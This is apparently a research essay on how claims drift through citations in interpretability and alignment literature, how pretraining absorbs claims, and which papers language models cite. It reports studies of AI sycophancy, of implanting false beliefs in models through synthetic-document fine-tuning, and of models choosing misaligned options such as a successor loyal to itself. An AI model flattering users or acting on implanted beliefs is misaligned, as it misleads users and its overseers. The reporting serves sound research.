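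| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023 | Neurons are "often" polysemantic | Superposition, as a hypothesis |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Neurons often respond to "seemingly unrelated features" | Superposition, "concept mismatch, or other causes" |
| Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | Neurons are "often observed to be" polysemantic | Three hypotheses, including superposition |
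| *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, 2024 | Neurons can be either kind | "Some researchers believe" there are more features than neurons |
| Naseem, February 2026 | Neurons "respond to multiple unrelated concepts" | Superposition, labelled a hypothesis |
| *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, June 2026 | Neurons "fire for multiple unrelated concepts" | "Because" of superposition |
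| *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, July 2026 | Neurons "encode multiple unrelated concepts" | "Due to" superposition |

The 2024 surveys handled this well. Anwar and colleagues kept the word "seemingly" and called for more work on the causes. Bereska and Gavves explained that features might not line up with individual neurons, or that noise during training might spread one feature over several neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites a mathematical result that chance alone can produce polysemantic neurons, even in a network with more neurons than features.

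By mid-2026, the two research papers were stating as fact that superposition causes polysemantic neurons. Lawrence Chan had warned against this in a 2024 forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which describes superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons and gives three ways they could arise without it. *Unboxing the Black Box* lists the post among its references, so his warning reached at least one survey.

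An earlier change is easier to miss. Olah and colleagues wrote that networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which could be true if one neuron in 50 were polysemantic. The 2023 paper cites them for a claim about how common such neurons are, that neurons often are polysemantic, and omits their belief that the typical neuron is understandable. The stronger claim was not what the cited essay had found, though it may have been justified by 2023, at least for language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that neurons in the early layers of these models are often extremely polysemantic.

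Naseem's citation for the claim that neurons respond to unrelated concepts is stranger. It is *Curve Detectors*, a study of the neurons that Olah and colleagues had offered as their first example of an understandable feature. Naseem may have meant to cite *Zoom In*, which appeared in the same year and has the same six authors in a different order. A reader who follows the reference will still find some of the best evidence for clean neurons.

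An explainer for beginners can be more careful than its source. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says that "as far as anyone can tell" the neuron that responds to both cats and cars isn't responding to a feature they share. The original essay ruled out a shared feature without that hedge.

### The challenge to the neuron claim

In October 2026, the book-length *Agentic Large Language Models* described a "current consensus" that researchers need to move beyond the neuron as the unit of interpretation. This probably described what researchers were doing accurately, since most interpretability tools are built on something other than neurons. But that same month, one of the people who had started the move away from neurons changed his mind.

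In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and his co-authors misread their evidence in 2020. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Superposition would require a later part of the network to read the car circuit's signal back out of the dog neurons, and he reports that none does. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no second published example. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay.

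Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to between 99% and 100% in the new version. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. He warns that these figures depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one job.

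Two technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They found that most of its neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

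That 1% contradicts the observation from 2020 less directly than it seems to. Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron adds to the model's output at one moment, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at which inputs activate it. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs are unrelated but the output is the same, so whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether a researcher examines its inputs or its output.

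The new figures are also hard to compare with the old ones because definitions differ. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an Anthropic study scored the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% combines changes in models, tools and criteria, so a meta-analysis of these numbers would be meaningless.

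Other researchers quickly objected. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. A more specific challenge concerns a test by Tigges and colleagues, who kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the main part of their model and found that its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or piece of text. The largest needed 21.5%, but that was about 20 times as many neurons.

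A survey written now could fairly say that some neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that researchers disagree about how many do, and that superposition is one proposed cause. In November, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition as one of the field's hypotheses. The 2024 surveys have held up better than the more confident papers from 2026, although less evidence was available in 2024.

### The claim that human feedback makes models sycophantic

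In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a preference model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model should learn to agree with them. This reasoning is so plausible that a writer might not check what the early studies found.

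The usual starting point is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They gave models a short biography of an invented user, then asked a question that user would have a view on. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, the largest models picked the user's likely answer more than 90% of the time. This sycophancy rose with model size, but models with no RLHF showed it about as often as models with a lot of RLHF. Perez and colleagues concluded that RLHF did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it, which is a much weaker claim than that RLHF causes it.

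In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reported on the forum LessWrong that, in a similar test, OpenAI's base models, which have had no training on human feedback, weren't sycophantic at any size. This contradicted Perez and colleagues but made the popular claim more plausible, because if base models aren't sycophantic, a later stage of training must be responsible. But that stage need not involve human feedback. Wei and colleagues at Google reported the same year, in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, that sycophancy also increased after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses.

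Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the most direct early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They examined records of people choosing between answers and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. But optimising answers against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others, and the model they followed through RLHF was already sycophantic at the start. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

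OpenAI accidentally provided another test in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The company said it had begun to reward the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. The update included several other changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

The evidence supports the claim that human feedback can make a model more sycophantic when raters reward agreement, but not that human feedback is the only cause or that RLHF always has this effect. Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did with small models.

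Naseem also distorts this literature by citing Sharma and colleagues for the claim that interpretability researchers have identified circuits responsible for sycophantic behaviour. Sharma and colleagues studied models' answers and people's preferences, and did not look for circuits. The survey adds that these findings "enable targeted debiasing interventions". This resembles what Greenberg called citation diversion, and it could mislead a funder or an engineer into thinking that researchers have already found the circuits and that there is no need to look for them.

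### The missing citation audit

No one appears to have published a study like Greenberg's that traces a claim through the whole citation network of AI safety papers. No one seems to have checked a random sample of the field's citations against their sources either, as researchers have often done in medicine. It is reasonable to expect similar distortions in alignment research, but nobody has measured them. The neuron and sycophancy claims can't be used to estimate a rate, because both are well-known disputes and so more likely than most claims to have a messy citation history.

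Distortions might be weaker in alignment research because researchers criticise each other quickly and in public. One forum response to Tigges and colleagues appeared after four days, and inneratom-ai had tested 23 models within 18 days. Medical researchers can't repeat a trial in that time. Cammarata also publicly withdrew his best-known evidence, whereas the team behind one critical β amyloid study never cited its finding again.

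But fast criticism only helps if people notice it, and both forum posts initially had single-digit scores and no comments. Results that are easy to check may also go unchecked. InceptionV1 is small and freely available, yet six years passed before one of the original authors showed that the car circuit had been misread.

The field's small size could make distortions worse. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, helped lead the Singapore Consensus and is a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 essay, *Curve Detectors*, the 2023 OpenAI study and both Goodfire pieces. Colleagues who share an employer may also share tools, assumptions and a reason to want a result to hold, and Goodfire's business depends on models being possible to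 understand. In Greenberg's case, all four supportive studies came from one laboratory, but researchers elsewhere could examine their own patients. When a company reports on a model it hasn't released, outsiders have no comparable way to check the result, and a survey author can do little more than repeat the company's wording.

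## What language models absorb from a literature in training

A claim about AI may appear in the paper that first reported it, in surveys, in the introductions of later papers, and in news stories and forum posts. All of these can end up in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Pretraining does not check whether the text is true.

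A sentence that occurs once among hundreds of billions of tokens changes the model's parameters only slightly, and later text can undo the change. A claim that occurs in hundreds of documents keeps pushing the parameters the same way. If each document words the claim differently, memorising one sentence won't help predict the others, so training favours parameters that connect the subject with the claim itself. The short claim that RLHF makes models sycophantic is probably repeated in many documents, and much more often than the finding by Perez and colleagues that models without RLHF were about as sycophantic.

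### Repetition and recall

In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when the pretraining data contained more relevant documents. Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* extends this result to academic references. Studies like Kandpal's estimate how often a fact appears in the training data by counting mentions of the people or things involved. The estimate may be too high, because a page can mention a person without stating the fact.

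Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment with small models (360 million parameters) whose pretraining data contained invented facts repeated a controlled number of times. The models' scores on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 repetitions to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If corrections follow the same pattern, one that appears 100 times might be learned fairly well even if the error appears 1,000 times, but one that appears only once or twice would be much less likely to be learned.

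*LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing facts from training data into models, reports that how often a fact appeared did not alone determine whether a model learned or forgot it. Timing also mattered, with models acquiring facts fastest in the last stretch of training. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones. A strong model may therefore have learned about an obscure failed replication that a weaker one missed.

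Later training does not easily teach a model what it missed. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on new text. How often a name had appeared in a model's earlier training best predicted whether the model learned or kept an updated fact about it. Models briefly learned updates about common names and then partly lost them. For several rare names, no model ever learned the updates.

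Repetition can only help with results that someone wrote down. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models inherit the published record's bias towards positive results. That bias would be hard to avoid if negative results go unpublished as often as they did in the antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite.

### Much-cited papers

People usually mention highly cited papers more often online, so citation counts offer a rough way to test how repetition affects what models learn about papers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave seven models the titles and abstracts of nearly 1,000 of the most cited articles from 2021 and a similar number of uncited ones, then asked them to guess each article's journal without web access. GPT-4.1 did best, naming the right journal for 56.8% of the highly cited articles and 6.4%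 of the uncited ones. GPT-4o mini was right for 32.6% and 2.7%.

Part of this gap may come from guessing. Highly cited papers tend to appear in famous journals, and *Nature* was GPT-4o mini's most common guess for these papers. The pattern was also weaker when Thelwall tested that model on one journal at a time. It recognised 42% of articles from *Physical Review B*, which had a median of nine citations, but only 6% from *Chemical Engineering Journal*, which had a median of 45. Within *Chemical Engineering Journal*, it did worse on the more cited articles.

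Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, then checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from making up details to recalling them, but its accuracy varied widely until about 1,250 citations, above which it reproduced references almost word for word. It learned titles and first authors first, while its accuracy on publication year was unrelated to citation count. The sample is small, and the 1,250 threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the nearly perfect group.

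Both studies are evidence about which papers models cite, but weaker evidence about which findings they learn. A model could repeat a paper's main claim correctly without retaining its source. It would then have trouble connecting the claim with later criticism of the paper. Thelwall suggests this is why models struggle with retractions.

### False facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training can make a model hold a false claim. For each of 24 false claims, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model used the description to generate 40,000 documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, totaling about 20 million tokens. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Fine-tuning means training a finished model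 further on a smaller set of text.

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything, so the researchers measured "depth of belief" in three ways. First, they checked whether the model applied the claim where it was only indirectly relevant. For instance, after training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven. Second, they challenged the model, either by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activations.

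The fine-tuned models used most of the false claims in related tasks and kept defending them under challenge, although some of the most absurd claims gave way. Models that had only received the claim in a prompt also applied it at first, but often abandoned it when challenged. The strictest probe, which Slocum and colleagues ran on a smaller model, could still distinguish many of the implanted claims from true ones:

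| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

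Belief in a claim typically appeared once the training data contained between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied while keeping their number at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the claim much more widely. A claim gets this kind of variety when it spreads from a review into introductions, textbooks and news stories, but not when it stays in a primary study that hardly anyone cites.

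The results were about the same whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to give more weight to text that looks reliable, so the effect of apparent credibility is not settled. If it is this small, a careful systematic review has no special weight in training compared with a careless blog post.

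### Notices that a document is false

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe adding a notice to the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

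When asked directly whether a document with one of these notices was trustworthy, the model found the notice and recognised that the document was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training it either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claim anyway. They could completely prevent the model from believing the claim only by training it on conversations with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

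Many qualifications in research papers resemble these notices. A limitations section may come several pages after the main result, and a failed replication or retraction notice is usually a separate document. If pretraining works like this experiment, a model could learn the conclusion almost as strongly as if it were unqualified, and learn the limitation as a separate fact or not at all. Words inside the claim, such as "may" or "in mice", might be retained better because the model has to predict them whenever the claim appears. The experiment didn't test this, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often broaden a claim even when summarising a text they have just been given. The notices were also contradicted more strongly than most limitations sections are, because everything below them asserted the claim without reservation.

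Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is imperfect evidence about pretraining on real papers. Half of the documents in the fine-tuning data concerned a single claim, whereas documents about any one real scientific claim make up a tiny share of pretraining data. Because of this concentration, models brought up the implanted claim in answers on other subjects, a problem that Slocum and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate. The synthetic documents also all agreed with one another, whereas real researchers publish rebuttals, and consistency was one of the features that made implanting work best. These differences suggest that the experiment exaggerates how easily a model absorbs a false claim. But a finished model can understand a notice, which a model early in pretraining cannot, so notices might have even less effect in pretraining.

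### Retracted papers and failed replications

Retractions provide a test with real papers, since the notice is public and usually separate from the original text. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted or corrected, or other researchers had questioned. They gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the papers scored between "internationally excellent" and "world leading" on the UK's research assessment scale.

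Rating a paper is an indirect test, so Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1.1% called the claim false. One claim the model endorsed was about the earliest known species of cheetah. Researchers had named the species from a forged fossil, and the journal retracted their paper in 2012.

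A retracted claim can still be true, and Thelwall and colleagues didn't ask about comparable claims from sound papers, so the study can't show whether retraction lowered the model's confidence. The model did doubt five claims every time, and three of them were about COVID-19. People had discussed the corrections to those three far more than the forged cheetah fossil, which fits the evidence on repetition, although OpenAI may also have trained the model to be cautious about public health.

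Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%, though the reasons they gave were usually wrong. The models had evidently learned something, because they called a sound paper retracted only about once in a thousand answers. They also tended to recognise the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of them, when chance would have produced fewer than one.

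The true figures may be somewhat higher. The prompt asked for an answer "from its title and abstract", and the models often replied that the text provided contained no sign of a retraction. They may have searched the abstract for a notice instead of drawing on what they had learned in training.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a different kind of test by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that remain valid, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they associated retraction with Boldt more than with particular papers.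 Some of the chatbots may have searched the web, so the results don't isolate what they learned in training.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of whether developers can delete individual claims after training, gives an example of a newer small model, OLMo 3 7B, confidently repeating an invalidated finding.

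No one appears to have tested whether models retain the information that a study failed to replicate. The nearest test, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025), had models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers reproduced the original effect. Other researchers had successfully replicated nine of the studies. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of target cases a method finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct, was 77%. If the target cases were the successful replications, predicting success every time would have scored 78%. The test also measures how well models imitate people rather than what they retain about replications.

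Failed replications may be harder for a model to learn about than retractions. Journals mark retracted papers clearly, often in the title, but they don't normally add anything to a paper when someone else fails to repeat its result.

### Both sides of a dispute

A model might also represent a dispute better than any single review. In Leng's study, most reviews that supported the heart diet cited only the favourable Oslo trial. A model trained on that whole literature would have processed those reviews, the ones that disagreed with them, and probably some of the trials. For alignment research, the training data would also include the forum posts that many surveys leave out.

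Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models retain both sides of a disagreement. They found 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which published sources conflict, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and put them to 32 models without web access. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers with both accounts rose with model size, from under 2% for the smallest model to 32% for the largest.

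Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each account. Models tended to give the more common account. More documents for the common account made a model more likely to recall the fact at all, and more documents for the rarer account was associated with a higher chance of giving both.

Reviewers may also give both accounts only about half the time. In Leng's study, 30 of the 62 reviews (48%) cited both the Oslo trial and at least one of the trials that counted against the diet. The comparison is loose because one of two birth dates may simply be a mistake, whereas a scientific dispute requires weighing the evidence as well as remembering both sides. The β amyloid literature would be a harder case than the diet trials because papers so rarely cited the critical studies.

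### The missing experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how the text about AI in pretraining data, which includes alignment papers, news and science fiction, affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in this text, and gave each one scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most discussion of AI removed, 51% with added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved systems. After further training for helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt encouraging good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the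 model with the positive documents 9%. But the model with the negative documents was now less misaligned than the ordinary one, reversing their earlier order. The filter removed discussion of AI in general, about 9% of the pretraining data, so the experiment can't show how much alignment papers contributed on their own.

No one appears to have done the same with review papers. A research team could pretrain two models on the same data, but replace the reviews in one model's data with other scientific text. The team could then ask both models about claims on which reviews and primary studies are known to differ, such as those Greenberg and Leng traced. The questions would cover how likely each claim is to be true, whom it applies to and whether researchers dispute it. If the model trained without reviews gave answers closer to the primary studies, the reviews would be part of the reason the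 other model's answers were further from them.

If both models overstated the claims equally, the result would be harder to interpret, because removing a review from the data doesn't remove its influence. Later papers repeat its account. For example, the papers that relied on the four central reviews in Greenberg's study would still be in the data.

Invented claims would avoid this problem. The team could write a small literature for each claim, including primary studies that disagree, then add a fair review to some, a distorted review to others and no review to the rest. All these literatures might fit into one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes ten pretraining experiments done in a single run, including one on how much text a model needs to learn a fact. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, a run that size would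 cost about $40,000, which many research groups could afford.

Small models may learn too little for the experiment to work. *Train Once, Answer All* estimates that roughly 0.003% of the training data had to cover a single text for a model with about one billion parameters to learn its contents robustly. In a run of 500 billion tokens, that share is 15 million. The 242 papers on β amyloid that Greenberg examined, at perhaps 10,000 tokens each, would total about 2.4 million. To detect any effect of reviews on a dispute of that size, the team would probably have to use a larger model or repeat the documents several times.

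## Which papers language models choose to cite

Language models remember much-cited papers better than obscure ones, so we would expect them to suggest those papers more often, and several research teams have found that they do. It is harder to establish whether models choose these papers because they are famous or because they are good, and whether letting models search the literature first helps.

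### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took 166 machine-learning papers that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The papers contained 3,066 references. They gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymised, and asked it to suggest the missing references from memory, without web access.

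About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the original papers cited. The gap persisted among papers of similar age, title length, venue and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced similar results. Most of the real suggestions had citation links to the original paper's references or to each other, so GPT-4 was not just listing famous papers at random.

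Imperfect recall may explain some of the gap. If a model gets an obscure paper's title wrong, the reference matches nothing and drops out of the comparison, while a famous paper stays in. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) checked for this in a larger experiment, reported in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 journal papers from many fields, and about 43% of the suggestions were real. The real suggestions had more citations even than an equal number of each paper's own most-cited references. About 90% were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

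Newer models also favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers models suggested had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. That comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also cite papers with counts well above their field's median.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps, given the sentences before and after. For the same kind of citation, the papers the models chose had been cited up to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose. The difference was largest when the models cited a paper to support a claim.

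The models were also less critical. Authors used 19% of their citations to disagree with a paper or contrast it with their own work, while the models did so in 11% to 17% of cases. In one gap, the authors had cited a paper for showing that language models fail at reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper suggesting that this ability may have emerged spontaneously. Part of the difference probably arises because the authors knew what they wanted to criticise and the models had to guess. A person filling the same gaps might also assume that most citations were not critical. But giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract hardly changed the result.

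### Fame and quality

None of this shows that the models chose badly. A paper may have 5,000 citations because it introduced a widely used method, and someone who wants background reading should probably start there. Since good papers tend to become famous, citation counts alone can't show whether a model is responding to a paper's quality or its fame.

The authors' reference lists are not a perfect standard either. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) used a language model to rate how relevant each reference was to the paper that cited it. The model rated 51% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of references from the best automated rankings. Authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as these rankings to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. But the rating model saw only the title and abstract of each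 cited paper, so it gave low ratings to references for standard tools that the authors had good reason to cite. It may also favor the same kinds of papers as the programs that made the rankings.

Researchers can separate the effect of fame from that of quality by changing a paper's apparent status but not its content. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the titles and abstracts of ten papers and asked for the best one on a given question. They then swapped details such as authors, venues and citation counts between high- and low-status papers. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases across all eight models, and in 22% to 27% for the three most capable. High-status papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52% of the recommendations with their own details and 33% after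 the swap.

So status affects the models' choices, but the newest models don't simply follow it. Some changes may be random, since the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. In another test, the researchers gave mid-ranking papers inflated citation counts and famous affiliations. Overall, the eight models picked these papers 27.1% of the time, barely more than the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance.

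Author names can also affect which papers a model cites. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) attached invented male or female names to real references. GPT-4o favoured the papers with male names when the list contained more of one gender than the other, but not when it contained equal numbers of each.

### A choice without visible fame

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, went further and removed all signs of status. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model to imitate another. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. Each prompt showed a model 30 of the papers, drawn at random, with their real titles and abstracts but with invented authors, randomly reassigned years, and no venues or citation counts. The model then wrote a short review or position piece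 citing at most ten of them.

Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did this 120 times, so each paper came up about 30 times per model. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each reference list with an equal number of papers drawn at random from the same 30.

They measured concentration in two ways. The simpler measure is the top tenth's share, the percentage of all citations that go to the most-cited tenth of papers. Suppose ten papers receive 10, 8, 6, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 and 0 citations, or 40 in total. The top tenth is one paper, and its share is 10/40 = 25%. If every paper had received four citations, the share would be 10%.

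The other measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, uses the whole list. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations. In the example, that is (10² + 8² + 6² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 3² + 2²)/40² = 254/1,600, or about 0.16, compared with 0.10 for an even split.

Random choice doesn't produce an even split, because some papers are lucky. The table shows the baseline and some of the models.

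| Who chose | Top tenth's share | Herfindahl–Hirschman index | Papers never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10% | 0.0083 | 0 |
| Random baseline | 15.6% | 0.0091 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (lowest share) | 23.3% | 0.0120 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 0.0143 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 0.0154 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 0.0157 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest share) | 30.2% | 0.0146 | 15 |

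By chance, the 12 most-cited papers would have received about 16 each of the nearly 1,200 citations, but the models gave them 23 to 30 each. Smaller and older models tended to be closer to the chance baseline, though the pattern was far from consistent.

### Eleven models with similar tastes

The models also tended to cite the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than it would have by choosing at random. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.65. In a principal component analysis, which looks for patterns shared across the models' scores, a single pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation, depending on how the researchers corrected for noise. Correlations were only a little higher between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83) than between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

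Using several models therefore helps less than it might seem. The researchers measured how much more any two reference lists overlapped than random lists would, which is mathematically equivalent to measuring excess concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Using all 11 models equally left 72% of the average model's excess, and the best mixture they found left 55% (95% confidence interval 49% to 61%). That mixture used only the three least concentrated models, and the best single model left 60%. Most of the improvement came from picking models with weaker preferences, and very little came from combining models with different preferences.

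### Repeated rounds

The researchers also tested the effect of adding the models' own papers to the pool. After each round of 120 prompts, they added the 120 new texts and drew the next sets of 30 from the enlarged pool. They used only OpenAI and Google models, because the Claude models kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. By the twelfth round, 120 of the 1,440 papers in the pool were originals.

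The models cited an original paper 33% of the times it appeared in the first round, and 63% in the last. One model reached 92%. But by the last round a typical set of 30 contained only 2.4 originals, so each text cited about 1.5 of them. The originals' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to about 16%, compared with about 8% if the models had chosen at random.

Part of the reason is competition. Within a single round, a model was up to three percentage points less likely to cite an original paper for each other original that happened to be in the same set. As originals became scarcer, each had fewer strong competitors, so this could happen without any change in the models' preferences.

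The experiment is a simplified model of a literature filling up with AI-written papers. In real searches, a citation often makes a paper more likely to appear, but in the experiment it never made a paper more likely to appear in a later set. The experiment may therefore understate how much attention would concentrate.

### Habit or judgement

The preference depends mostly on what the papers are about. GPT-5 mini favoured almost exactly the same papers after the researchers had models reword every title and abstract. When they moved the titles and abstracts to different records, its preferences moved with the text. They attribute about 90% of the variation in its preferences to content and another 5% to the invented authors and years, mostly the surnames.

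The models tended to cite papers on core methods and theory over papers on applications. For example, they often cited "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and avoided a paper on detecting objects in 3D. They may have learned from the literature which kinds of paper people cite, or they may have chosen papers on core methods because a general review of distillation needs those more than a paper on 3D detection. Alemohammad and colleagues say their results fit either explanation.

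Models agreed much less about the AI-written papers from the later rounds (correlation 0.20) than about the originals (0.68). That fits the first explanation slightly better, since a general sense of quality should apply to new papers too. But each model's citation rates also varied less across the AI-written papers, so there were smaller differences for the models to agree on.

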